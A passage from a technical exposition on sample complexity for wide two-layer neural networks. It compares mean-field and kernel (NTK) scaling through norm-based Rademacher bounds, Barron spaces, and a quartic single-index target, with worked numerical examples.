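The initial lengths must have a bounded density, and the initial risk in the limit of large d must be below 1, which is the risk of a network that always outputs zero. The second condition looks stronger than necessary. By the formula above, the run with Δ = 0.8 started with a risk of about 1.6. Other runs, over a range of Δ, started from even smaller weights and higher risks, and ended with risks close to the theoretical optimum.

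In a harder version of the problem, the two classes differ only within an unknown subspace of dimension γd, where γ is a fixed fraction, so the network has to learn to ignore the other directions. By symmetry, each neuron can now be described by two numbers, the lengths of the parts of w inside and outside the subspace, and order d examples are again enough. A random weight vector already has about a fraction γ of its squared length inside the subspace, which makes the search easier. If only one direction out of d mattered, the fraction would be about 1/d, and t\* could grow with d.

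For this harder version, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari reduced the required width from C₀d to C₀, a constant independent of the dimension. The number of examples stayed at order d, which they describe as optimal. The improvement came from a better estimate of the force that the other neurons exert on a given neuron. This force is an average of N random vectors, and the 2018 proof bounded its error at order √(D/N). But each vector has bounded length, and an average of N independent vectors of bounded length typically has an error of order 1/√N in any dimension.

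### A failure that the equation predicts

The two runs with d = 320 whose final risk depended on the initial scale used the same two classes, with Δ = 0.5. Mei and colleagues used the theory to design the failure. They changed the activation function so that a network with all its weights at zero would be a stable stationary point. The new function equals −2.5 for negative inputs, falls to −4 at 0.5, and rises to 7.5 at 1.5.

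In the run with initial scale 0.1, the weighted input w·x had a standard deviation of only 0.15 in the wide class and 0.05 in the narrow class. Nearly all inputs therefore landed in the flat or decreasing part of the activation function. The network's output was about −2.6 everywhere, which is too low for both classes. Larger weights would have lowered the output further, so gradient descent shrank them almost to zero.

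With an initial scale of 0.4, the standard deviation in the wide class was 0.6. Enough inputs reached the steep rise that longer weights increased the output, and this run ended with a small risk.

At zero weights every neuron outputs −2.5, so the risk is ½(3.5² + 1.5²) = 7.25, far worse than always answering zero. The network assigns every input to the narrow class and is wrong half the time, which matches the error rate of 0.5 that Mei and colleagues measured in the failed run. The one-dimensional equation, which describes infinitely many neurons trained on exact gradients, collapses in the same way. Neither a wider network nor a longer stream of examples would have helped, so the failed run illustrates width-independence just as the successful one does.

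### What the argument needs

The count k = t\*/ε is useful only if training uses fresh examples, t\* is bounded, the activation function and data are regular enough for the theorem, and the network has enough neurons.

Updates follow the gradient of the population risk on average only while the examples are fresh, because the weights already depend on any example that is reused. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that the theorem also applies to repeated data if one takes the data distribution to be the n training examples, drawn at random with replacement. The limiting equation then describes the training error, so the result does not cover performance on new data.

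Mei and colleagues did not expect the restriction to a single pass to matter much, since large-scale training visited each example only a few times and existing theory suggested little benefit from more passes. Montanari acknowledges in his lecture that several passes are often useful in practice, even with large datasets. For single-index targets, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that using all the examples at every step reduces the number of examples needed. So k is the number of examples that one particular training method needs, and other methods may need fewer.

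A bounded t\* matters because a longer training time requires more steps and lets more error build up. Mei and colleagues prove a much more general convergence theorem for gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, in which the training time T does not depend on N. However, their proof suggests that T can grow exponentially with D, and the theorem requires 1/ε to be at least of order e^(C₀T)·D. The number of examples needed for the guarantee could then be doubly exponential in D, though still independent of N.

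The regularity conditions are less restrictive for this problem than they look, because V and U are averages over Gaussian inputs, which smooths out the activation function's two corners. Mei and colleagues also tried ReLU neurons, which the theorem excludes, on the harder version of the problem, where 60 of the 320 directions are informative. They trained the offsets and output weights as well, so the reduced equation had four variables per neuron. It matched training well for about the first million steps. The risk fell to a very small value, with long flat stretches on the way.

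Nobody has given an explicit number of neurons that is enough, but the network needs enough of them to make its random variation small compared with the target outputs of +1 and −1. A rough calculation bounds this variation. The output of one neuron lies between −2.5 and 7.5, so its standard deviation over random weight directions is at most 5. The average of N independent neurons therefore has a standard deviation of at most 5/√N, regardless of the dimension d. This bound is 0.18 at N = 800 but 1.6 at N = 10, where the variation could completely hide the difference between the classes.

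## Networks with bounded weights, whatever the training method

An older argument bounds the gap between training error and population risk for every network whose weights stay below a given size. Unlike the count k = t\*/ε, it holds for any training method and doesn't require fresh examples.

### Margins and small weights

Bartlett's version of the argument concerns classification with labels +1 and −1. A network that outputs 0.9 on a positive example and one that outputs 0.001 are both right, but a tiny change to the weights could make the second wrong. Counting parameters ignores this difference. For instance, Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, derived a sample size from the number of weights and the share of training examples classified correctly. Bartlett counts an answer as "distinctly correct" only if the output has the right sign and a magnitude of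 at least γ, called the margin.

The analysis replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that the networks can label in every combination while keeping each output at least γ above or below a reference level for that point. Flipping a label then requires moving an output by at least 2γ, and networks with small weights can do this independently at only a limited number of points. If the output weights of a two-layer sigmoid network have magnitudes that sum to at most A, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order A²d/γ², up to logarithms, for any number of hidden neurons, although the VC dimension of the same class is infinite with no limit on the number of neurons.

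If the magnitudes of each hidden neuron's input weights also sum to at most A, Bartlett shows that the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most an error estimate from the training set plus a term of order A³√(log d / n). The estimate is closely related to the squared error. If the average squared error on the training set is 0.05, at most 20% of the examples can have an output with the wrong sign or a magnitude below 0.5, because each such example contributes at least 0.25 to the sum of squares.

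This bound does not depend on the width, but it depends strongly on A. If all the weights double, the bound requires 2⁶ = 64 times as many examples. A newer technique reduces this factor to 16 and has a much shorter proof.

### Correlation with random signs

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Take n inputs, give each one a sign sₖ = ±1 by flipping a fair coin, and find the function in the class that correlates best with the signs. The complexity is the average of this best correlation over all the coin flips:

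Rad = E sup_f (1/n) Σₖ sₖ f(xₖ).

A single fixed function has complexity zero, because it is as likely to correlate negatively with random signs as positively. A class of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 has complexity 1 if it can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the inputs.

By a standard theorem, this limits overfitting. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than the network's output. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

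population risk ≤ training error + 2 Rad + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where Rad is now also an average over the draw of the inputs. Since this holds for all the functions simultaneously, it does not matter how training picks one of them. The squared loss also qualifies if the outputs and labels are bounded, though with larger constants.

Now let a ReLU network under mean-field scaling have output weights |aᵢ| ≤ A, input weights of length |wᵢ| ≤ B, and inputs of length |x| ≤ R (in this section, R is a length, not the risk). *Machine Learning Theory*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Lin and Wang, 2021), gives the four steps of the proof for a network without a prefactor.

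1. Swap the order of the two sums. The network's correlation with the signs is (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ S(wᵢ), where S(w) = (1/n) Σₖ sₖ σ(w·xₖ) is the correlation of one neuron.
2. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the network's correlation is at most A times the largest |S(w)|. The network reaches this value when all N neurons share the best w and have the same output weight, A or −A. One neuron alone would do just as well, so the complexity is exactly the same at N = 1 and N = 80,000.
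3. Dropping the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2, because the coin flips are symmetric and S(0) = 0. We can then replace σ(w·x) by w·x, because the ReLU never changes faster than its input, and a result known as the contraction lemma shows that this cannot lower the expected maximum. What remains is the maximum of w·v over |w| ≤ B, with v = (1/n) Σₖ sₖxₖ, and this equals B|v|.
4. In the average of |v|², the products of different signs cancel and leave (1/n²) Σₖ |xₖ|² ≤ R²/n. So |v| is at most R/√n on average.

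Together these give

Rad ≤ 2ABR/√n.

With A = 2 and B = R = 1, the term 2 Rad equals 8/√n, which falls to 0.1 at n = 6,400. At 95% confidence, the last term of the theorem adds 0.015.

### The same bound with 1/√N

Changing the prefactor from 1/N to 1/√N multiplies every function in the class by √N. If the bounds on the weights stay the same, the complexity of the class also grows by a factor of √N, and the number of examples needed for the same guarantee grows by a factor of N.

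| Width N | Weights if d = 40 | Examples with prefactor 1/N | Examples with prefactor 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 32,800 | 6,400 | 5.1 million |
| 8,000 | 328,000 | 6,400 | 51 million |
| 80,000 | 3.3 million | 6,400 | 512 million |

The sample sizes in the last column exceed 150 examples per weight, which is worse than counting parameters. The growth is a real property of the class, because the class includes networks whose neurons are all identical and whose outputs are therefore of order √N. But training under kernel scaling does not produce such networks, because the random signs mostly cancel and each neuron moves only by order 1/√N. So the table shows only that a separate limit on each weight describes these networks badly, and does not prove that kernel training needs more data at larger widths.

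It is better to measure how far the neurons have moved. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) multiply each neuron's distance from its starting point by the magnitude of its output weight and sum the products. Under kernel scaling, each of the N neurons contributes about 1/√N · 1/√N = 1/N, so the total is of order one. Their bound on the generalization gap contains this total and a second term for the untrained neurons, and otherwise depends on the width only through logarithms. They argue that the second term does not grow with N under Kaiming initialization, a common rule for scaling the initial weights.

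They also computed the bound for trained networks. One task was to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, using 13,007 images and networks with widths from 64 to 262,144. The widest network had over 200 million weights. The bound stayed below 1 at every width, while each of the earlier bounds they tested exceeded 1 in at least some settings. This is an improvement, but still a weak guarantee for a two-class task, where random guessing is right half the time.

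### The path norm

For ReLU neurons, separate limits on A and B are stricter than necessary. Doubling a neuron's output weight and halving its input weights leaves its contribution unchanged, so only the product |aᵢ||wᵢ| matters. The average of these products over the neurons is the path norm, P. Replacing AB with P in the proof above gives Rad ≤ 2PR/√n. Lin and Wang describe the limit on P as a fixed budget that the network can divide among any number of neurons. A few neurons can therefore be very large if the others are small.

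Other activation functions lack this scaling property. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) handles them by adding the sum of the output weights to the norm. Lei and Xie point out that this sum grows like √N when the output weights have size 1/√N, so this method suits mean-field scaling better than kernel scaling.

There is also a choice of how to measure the input weights. If the input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the length R can be as large as √d, and the bound above asks for a number of examples proportional to d. Replacing the length |w| by the sum of the magnitudes of its entries, ‖w‖₁, gives a path norm Q that suits targets with few relevant inputs. *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2018) proves that

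Rad ≤ 2Q √(2 log(2d)/n)

at every width, so the number of examples grows only with log d.

### Targets with a small norm

A target function f also has a norm, called the Barron norm. It is the smallest possible average of |a|‖w‖₁ over ρ, among all neuron distributions ρ for which the infinite network computes exactly f. The functions with finite Barron norm form a Barron space. This definition fits mean-field scaling because both use an average over ρ.

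The single-index target y = (x₁ + x₂)² is simple enough to work out. Write z = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 2 if each input lies between −1 and 1. Then

z² = ∫₀² 2 max(0, z − b) db + ∫₀² 2 max(0, −z − b) db,

so a continuous family of ReLU neurons computes the target. Counting the offset as one more weight, the neuron with offset −b has input weights that sum to 2 + b in magnitude. The norm is therefore at most 2 · ∫₀² 2(2 + b) db = 24, whatever the number of irrelevant inputs. By contrast, the curvature of sin(m(x₁ + x₂)) is of order m², so the same construction gives a norm that grows at least as fast as m². Functions that oscillate quickly are expensive.

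For a class with Q = 24, the 2018 bound brings the Rademacher complexity down to 0.1 after about 2.0 million examples at d = 40 and 4.1 million at d = 4,000. Measuring the weights by their length gives a slightly smaller norm, about 14.4, but raises the number of examples to 3.4 million and 331 million. All four sample sizes are very large for a target with about 40 unknowns at d = 40. The bound reliably shows which quantities the sample size does not depend on, but it is a poor estimate of the sample size.

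Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, tighten the rate and allow unbounded noise in the labels, such as Gaussian noise. They consider the network that minimizes the squared training error plus λ times its path norm, and clip its outputs to a fixed range. If the target's Barron norm is at most Q, the excess of its risk over the best achievable is at most of order

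λ + Q²/N + Q²d² n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)),

leaving out a logarithm and a term for extreme labels. The width appears only in Q²/N, the cost of approximating the target with finitely many neurons, so extra neurons can only improve the bound.

The new exponent is 0.58 at d = 5 but only 0.51 at d = 40, compared with 0.5 in earlier bounds. With a million examples and d = 40, the better exponent reduces the last term by about 15%, while the factor d² multiplies it by 1,600. The faster rate therefore matters mainly in low dimensions.

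For the hardest targets in a Barron space, the excess risk of any kernel method falls no faster than n^(−1/d), a lower bound that Liu and colleagues take from earlier work. At d = 40, halving the error could then take a kernel method about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many examples, compared with about four times as many for the norm-limited network. Liu and colleagues' experiments are too small to test this properly. With d = 3 and a single ReLU neuron as the target, the kernel and path-norm methods improved at the same rate. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the path-norm method had a clearly lower test error, but its solver was slow and unstable.

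Keeping the norm small also restricts what a network can represent. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses Rademacher complexity to prove a lower bound on the approximation error of norm-constrained networks.

### When the target is itself a wide network

The bound depends on the complexity of the target, through its norm, but not on the learner's width N, so some targets still require many samples. A target that is itself a wide random network illustrates the difference between the learner's width and the target's complexity.

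*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies targets with k hidden neurons, where k is proportional to d. The target has random weights and a prefactor of 1/√k, which keeps its output of order one. Each neuron's input weight vector has length about one, so the path norm P is about k · 1/√k = √k. The inputs are Gaussian, with length R of about √d. The norm bound Rad ≤ 2PR/√n is then roughly 2√(kd/n). This becomes small only when n is well above kd, so in this case the bound amounts to counting the target's parameters, though not the learner's.

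An upper bound cannot show that so many examples are necessary, so Barbier and colleagues calculate the Bayes-optimal error. This is the lowest average error that any method can achieve given the data and full knowledge of how the target was drawn. They use heuristic methods from statistical physics and take n proportional to d², which is also the order of kd. When n/d² is small, even the optimal learner finds only certain combinations of the target's weights, and its error falls slowly. Above a critical ratio, for many choices of activation function and weights, its neurons begin to align with those of the target and the error falls faster. No learner can have a lower average error than the optimal one, so widening the network cannot avoid the slow phase.

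Practical algorithms may do even worse. In Barbier and colleagues' tests, a sampling method got stuck before reaching the aligned solution when the target's input weights were all ±1. With Gaussian weights, the standard optimizer Adam could find that solution, but in time that grew exponentially with d. The evidence of difficulty was weaker for some choices of output weights.

A follow-up paper, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), extends the calculation to several hidden layers and finds that deeper targets are harder to learn. It also compares the optimal two-layer network with a model with fixed random features. With d = 150 and k = 75, the network did better with 11,325 parameters than the random-feature model did with 33,750 trainable weights.

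In both papers the learner has the same architecture as the target, so neither varies the learner's width independently of the target's. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) trains some networks narrower than the target, but none wider. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) also uses matching widths, with k large but much smaller than d, and again takes the number of examples proportional to the number of parameters.

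In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) vary the two widths independently. Neuron i computes (wᵢ·x)², so the network's output depends on the weights only through the d × d matrix Z = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ. At d = 40 this symmetric matrix has 820 free entries, whether there are 100 neurons or 100,000. Weight decay adds a multiple of Σᵢ|wᵢ|², which is the trace of Z, to the training loss, so the penalty also depends only on Z.

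Under some simplifying assumptions, their analysis gives a threshold width below d. When the network is wider than this threshold, gradient descent with weight decay reaches the best Z of any rank, so adding neurons no longer changes the solution. In narrower networks, the result depends on the number of neurons per input dimension, and training can end at a higher loss. With very weak weight decay and no label noise, the number of examples needed for exact recovery of the target depends on both widths.

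### Whether training keeps the norm small

The norm bound is useful only if training ends with both a small norm and a small training error. Bartlett thought the result supported weight decay and early stopping, and mean-field scaling gives a simple justification for both. For the bounded activation functions in the 2019 theorem, output weights grow at most in proportion to training time, so stopping at a fixed time limits them at every width.

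Weight decay adds λ times the average of ½(aᵢ² + |wᵢ|²) to the training loss. Gradient descent with small enough steps on the full training set never increases this total. If the loss and the average both start at 1 and λ = 0.05, the total starts at 1.05, so the average can never exceed 21. Since ½(a² + |w|²) is at least |a||w|, the path norm cannot exceed 21 either. This limit does not depend on N or require training to reach a global minimum, but it does not guarantee a low training error. A smaller λ makes the data easier to fit but weakens the limit.

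Rescaling a ReLU neuron so that |a| = |w| leaves its output unchanged and makes its weight-decay penalty, ½(a² + |w|²), equal to its term in the path norm, |a||w|. Lin and Wang conclude that, among networks that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1, minimizing the weight-decay penalty and minimizing the path norm give the same function. Equivalently, this function has the largest possible margin for its path norm. If γ_N is the largest margin that N neurons can achieve with path norm 1, the classification error is at most about 4R/(γ_N √n). With R = 1 and γ_N = 0.2, the bound is 0.1 at n = 40,000.

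A wider network can copy a narrower one with its extra neurons set to zero, so γ_N never falls as N grows and the bound never gets worse. Lin and Wang cite a proof by Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma that n + 1 neurons already achieve the largest margin possible at any width, so adding more neurons than that doesn't improve the bound.

Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma also study whether training can find such solutions in *Regularization Matters* (2020). They prove that for infinitely wide two-layer networks, a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the loss with weight decay in a polynomial number of steps. They construct a classification problem that the best network with weight decay learns from order d examples, while the kernel that describes training under kernel scaling needs order d².

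The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) leads to a similar solution even without weight decay. Once every training example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the norm grows without limit. But the predicted class depends only on the sign of the output, so the relevant quantity is the margin divided by the norm. Chizat and Bach (2020) proved that for infinitely wide ReLU-type networks, gradient descent on this loss tends to the classifier that maximizes this ratio, if the direction of the weights converges. If the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, the resulting margin does not shrink as irrelevant inputs are added. Their theorem does not give a convergence rate or a sufficient width. The squared loss lacks this guarantee when the labels are noisy, because long training can increase the norm as the network fits the noise.

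Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2026), in *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks*, study a network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while the other two are trained. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the training loss falls exponentially fast in the infinite-width limit. They also define function spaces that contain the solutions reached by training, and bound the Rademacher complexity of those spaces.

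For ordinary two-layer networks, finding a solution with a small norm can be hard. Liu and colleagues assume that training reaches the global minimum and note that optimization over a Barron space is generally NP-hard. They give an equivalent convex problem, but its size grows like (n/r)^r, where r is the rank of the data matrix, so it is practical only when r is small. Parities illustrate the gap between sample complexity and optimization. The product of k inputs, each equal to ±1, is a zigzag function of their sum with about k bends, so its Barron norm is at most of order k². By the norm bound, a number of examples polynomial in k is enough, even when k = d, but the bound doesn't show how gradient descent could find the right weights.

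## A quartic target: mean-field scaling compared with kernel scaling

For some simple targets, we can follow gradient descent to the end and count the examples it needs. We can then compare mean-field scaling with kernel scaling. Kernel scaling also has a limit that does not depend on width, which is regression with a fixed kernel.

### Fixed and moving kernels

A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σₖ βₖ K(xₖ, x), and training fits only the coefficients βₖ.

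Gradient descent on a network works in a similar way, except that the kernel can change. To see this, put an extra factor α in front of a mean-field network:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(x; θᵢ).

Setting α = 1 gives mean-field scaling and α = √N gives kernel scaling. Let u(x) = y(x) − f(x) be the remaining error, and measure time so that the output changes at a rate of order one. With exact gradients,

dθᵢ/dt = (1/α) E[u(x) ∇φ(x; θᵢ)],

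du(x)/dt = −E[H(x, x′) u(x′)], with the average taken over x′,

H(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇φ(x; θᵢ)·∇φ(x′; θᵢ).

The equation for u follows from the chain rule. The neurons move at a rate proportional to 1/α, but the output multiplies their contributions by α, so α cancels. H is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

After time t, a neuron has moved by about t/α, so H has changed by about the same amount. The effect on u builds up to about t²/α. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari prove that, if the output weights stay fixed, replacing H by its initial value changes u by at most a constant times D^(3/2) t²/α. For D = 100 and t = 1, this bound is small only if α is well above 1,000, which under kernel scaling means well over a million neurons. For t = 10, the network needs more than 10 billion neurons. With α held fixed, a network can therefore behave like a kernel method early in training and show mean-field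 behaviour later.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training with nearly frozen weights lazy. Their criterion for it is that

κ = |f₀ − y| · |D²f₀| / |Df₀|²

be much smaller than one, where f₀ is the initial output and Df₀ and D²f₀ are its first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α divides κ by α, as long as the initial output stays bounded. For a two-layer network with prefactor c, they show that κ is on average at most of order 1/√N + 1/(Nc). At a million neurons, leaving out constants, that is 0.002 under kernel scaling and about 1 under mean-field scaling. Width is not essential, since a small network also becomes lazy if its initial output is zero and α is large.

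The initial kernel is an average over N random neurons, so it approaches a fixed limit as N grows. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the finite-width kernel predicts about as well as its infinite-width limit once Nd is well above n. With d = 100 and a million examples, that means well over 10,000 neurons. Beyond this point, adding neurons barely changes the predictions or the number of examples needed.

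### Why a fixed kernel needs about dᵏ examples

If the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and the initial weights point in random directions, the initial kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it contains no information about which direction matters to the target.

Now consider the polynomials of degree k on the sphere that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. The number of linearly independent ones is

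B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, k − 1) ≈ dᵏ/k!,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

| Degree k | B(d, k) at d = 10 | B(d, k) at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 54 | 5,049 |
| 3 | 210 | 171,600 |
| 4 | 660 | 4,416,225 |

With n examples, the degree-k part of a kernel prediction is a combination of n functions, one per training input, which span at most n of the B(d, k) dimensions. Because the inputs are random and no direction is special, these functions capture on average at most a fraction n/B(d, k) of the squared size of any given degree-k target, however we choose the coefficients. At d = 100, a kernel method with 1.1 million examples therefore captures on average at most a quarter of the quartic part.

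This applies even when the target depends on only one direction. Someone who knew the direction would only have to fit a curve, but the kernel method has to estimate millions of coefficients. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the matching positive result that if n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), kernel regression learns the best approximation of degree ℓ and nothing beyond it, and no other kernel of this type does better. The result also covers the tangent kernels of deeper fully connected networks.

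Suppose the target is a single neuron whose activation function is smooth, bounded and increasing. Gradient descent on one neuron learns it from about d log d examples. A very wide network under kernel scaling can't learn it from any number of examples polynomial in d, because the activation function has polynomial components of arbitrarily high degree. More neurons seem to make the network worse, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari trace this to the prefactor 1/√N. They expect order d examples to be enough under mean-field scaling, but they support this with numerical solutions and a partial argument rather than a full proof.

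Mean-field training has an advantage because it changes the kernel to suit the target. Takakura and Suzuki (2024) study this change when the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden ones, in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*. For a single-index target, the alignment between the kernel and the target starts at no more than order 1/√d and rises to order one. Their training method adds noise and weight decay of strength λ, and the guaranteed running time can be exponential in 1/λ.

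### The quartic problem

Ordinary gradient descent is harder to analyse, and many earlier proofs of an advantage over kernels changed the algorithm, for instance by training the layers one after the other. Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, avoid such changes. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and the target is y = h(q·x), where the direction q and the even quartic polynomial h are both unknown. The network is

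f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with |wᵢ| = 1.

The network has no offsets or trainable output weights, and σ is another quartic polynomial. Training follows the gradient on a fixed set of n examples and projects each weight vector back to length one. It uses all the examples throughout, so the number of steps doesn't determine the number of examples.

Let sᵢ = q·wᵢ be the overlap of neuron i with the hidden direction. In the infinite-width limit the neurons stay symmetric around q, and for large d the population loss is approximately

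½σ₂²(m₂ − γ₂)² + ½σ₄²(m₄ − γ₄)².

Here m₂ and m₄ are the averages of s² and s⁴ over the neurons, σ₂ and σ₄ are the sizes of the quadratic and quartic parts of the activation function, and γ₂ and γ₄ are the target's quadratic and quartic parts divided by those of the activation function. The network learns the target by giving the overlaps the right second and fourth moments.

For example, take γ₂ = 0.1 and γ₄ = 0.02. Both moments are correct if half the neurons have overlap ±0.447 and the other half have overlap zero. If all the neurons have the same overlap s, the second moment requires s² = 0.1, which makes the fourth moment 0.01, half the required value. The network therefore has to find q and also have the right distribution of overlaps with it.

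The proof assumes that γ₂ is positive but small and that γ₄ lies between 1.1γ₂² and a constant multiple of γ₂². It also requires σ₂ and σ₄ to be of similar size, d to be large, and the constant and odd parts of the target to be zero. The quadratic part matters most because it starts the neurons moving towards q.

### Three phases of training

In the limit, each overlap approximately obeys

ds/dt = −(1 − s²)(2σ₂²D₂s + 4σ₄²D₄s³), with D₂ = m₂ − γ₂ and D₄ = m₄ − γ₄.

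A random unit vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with q. At the start both moments are too small, so D₂ ≈ −γ₂, and the cubic term is negligible. The equation reduces to ds/dt ≈ 2σ₂²γ₂s, so the overlaps grow exponentially and take a time of about log d/(4σ₂²γ₂) to get from 1/√d to order one. In this first phase the overlaps of nearly all the neurons grow by the same factor, but the loss hardly falls.

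In the second phase, many neurons have substantial overlaps and the loss falls quickly. The phase ends when one of the moments reaches its target value.

In the third phase the neurons could get stuck, because the quadratic and quartic errors can push in opposite directions and cancel at some overlap r. If every neuron sat at r, training would stop with the wrong answer. Mahankali and colleagues rule this out with the function Φ(s) = log(s/√(1 − s²)). Substituting the equation for s gives, for two neurons with positive overlaps s and s′,

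d/dt [Φ(s) − Φ(s′)] ≈ −4σ₄²D₄(s² − s′²).

If the second moment reaches its target first, D₄ is still negative, so the neurons keep spreading apart and can't all gather at r. If the fourth moment reaches its target first, the neurons move closer together, but m₂ ≤ γ₂ and m₄ ≥ γ₄ ≥ 1.1γ₂². If they were all at r, their overlaps would be identical and m₄ would equal m₂² ≤ γ₂², so they can't all gather there either. The full proof also has to deal with neurons close to 0 or 1.

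### Where d³ comes from

A real network has finitely many neurons and examples, so its neurons drift away from those of the limit. The general bound from the coupling argument grows like e^(KT). Here T is of order log d, so the bound is a power of d with an unknown exponent, and it can't establish an improvement on d⁴. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025), Glasgow, Wu and Bruna note that arguments of this kind are useful only for training times up to about log d.

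Mahankali and colleagues compare the growth of the drift with the growth of the overlaps. In the first phase both grow at most at the same exponential rate, so the drift grows by about √d. A rough calculation, leaving out logarithms, then recovers their exponents:

- Using n examples instead of the whole population displaces a neuron by about √(d/n), which grows to d/√n. The proof needs the average drift to stay below 1/√d, so n has to exceed d³.
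- Using N neurons instead of infinitely many displaces a neuron by about d/√N, which grows to d^(3/2)/√N. Keeping this below 1/√d requires N to exceed d⁴.

If the drift grew twice as fast as the overlaps, it would grow by a factor of d. The same calculation would then require n > d⁴, which would remove the advantage over kernels. A cruder bound suffices for the later phases because they are short, at least when d is enormous.

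The theorem shows that d^3.1 examples are enough, up to logarithms, for any width from about d^4.05 to some fixed higher power of d. Gradient descent with small discrete steps needs the same number of examples and a polynomial number of steps. For kernels, Mahankali and colleagues prove that with at most d⁴/(ln d)⁶ examples, there is at least a one-half probability that the error is at least three quarters of the squared size of the quartic part.

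### The gap at d = 100

| Quantity | Expression | Value at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, mean-field scaling | d^3.1 | 1.6 million |
| Examples, fixed kernel | d⁴ | 100 million |
| Independent quartic polynomials | B(d, 4) | 4.4 million |
| Examples up to which the kernel theorem applies | d⁴/(ln d)⁶ | 10,500 |
| Neurons, mean-field scaling | d^4.05 | 130 million |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the kernel needs 63 times as many examples. Most of that factor comes from leaving out the 4! in d⁴/4!. There are only 4.4 million independent quartic polynomials, less than three times the mean-field figure, which has unknown constants of its own. The two theorems as stated don't show a gap at this size either, because the (ln d)⁶ keeps the kernel bound below d^3.1 until d reaches roughly 500 million.

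The guaranteed accuracy is also weak. The theorem bounds the loss by a constant times (σ₂² + σ₄²)/(log log d)², and 1/(log log d)² is 0.43 at d = 100. In the example with γ₂ = 0.1 and γ₄ = 0.02, always predicting zero gives a loss of about 0.005 if σ₂ = σ₄ = 1. So the result proves an advantage as d grows without limit, but we can't use it to determine which method would do better at d = 100.

The advantage could well be larger than the proof shows. When the target has a quadratic part, earlier work found that a single-neuron network can learn from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Mahankali and colleagues leave open whether their wide network can learn from fewer than d³ examples, and whether their result extends to ReLU neurons and to arbitrarily small errors.

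### What kernels do well

Kernel scaling has much better guarantees for fitting the training data. Chizat and colleagues prove that if α is large enough and the initial network can adjust its outputs on all the training examples independently, a strongly convex training loss falls exponentially fast to its minimum. According to Misiakiewicz and Montanari, later work with a suitable scaling and initialization reduced the required width to Nd of order n log n. For 1.6 million examples and 100 inputs, that is about 230,000 neurons, ignoring constants, compared with 130 million in the quartic theorem. This guarantee covers only the training error, but kernel theory also precisely predicts the error on new data, including when the network fits noisy labels exactly and still generalizes.

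Fixed kernels also do well when the target has low degree or the inputs vary in only a few directions. If the 100-dimensional inputs all lie on a sphere in a 10-dimensional subspace, there are 660 independent quartic polynomials to learn instead of 4.4 million.

For targets on the unit circle, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, found that NTK regression matched or beat trained networks when the target was smooth and had a limited range of frequencies. NTK regression is at a disadvantage for a sawtooth function composed with itself L times, where it needs at least order 4^L examples, while the theoretical minimum for suitable depth-L networks is polynomial in L. High-dimensional inputs can't explain this gap, since a circle has one dimension. The comparison is with the best possible estimator, so it doesn't show that gradient descent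 reaches the minimum.

Experiments suggest that lazy training is often a poor choice in practice. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional data generated by three neurons. Larger initial weights made training lazier and increased the test error until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model. Convolutional image classifiers also got worse as training became lazier.

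### An advantage under every input distribution

Earlier proofs that learned features beat fixed ones all assumed a particular distribution of inputs, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that learned features can keep an advantage even when the learner must handle every distribution.

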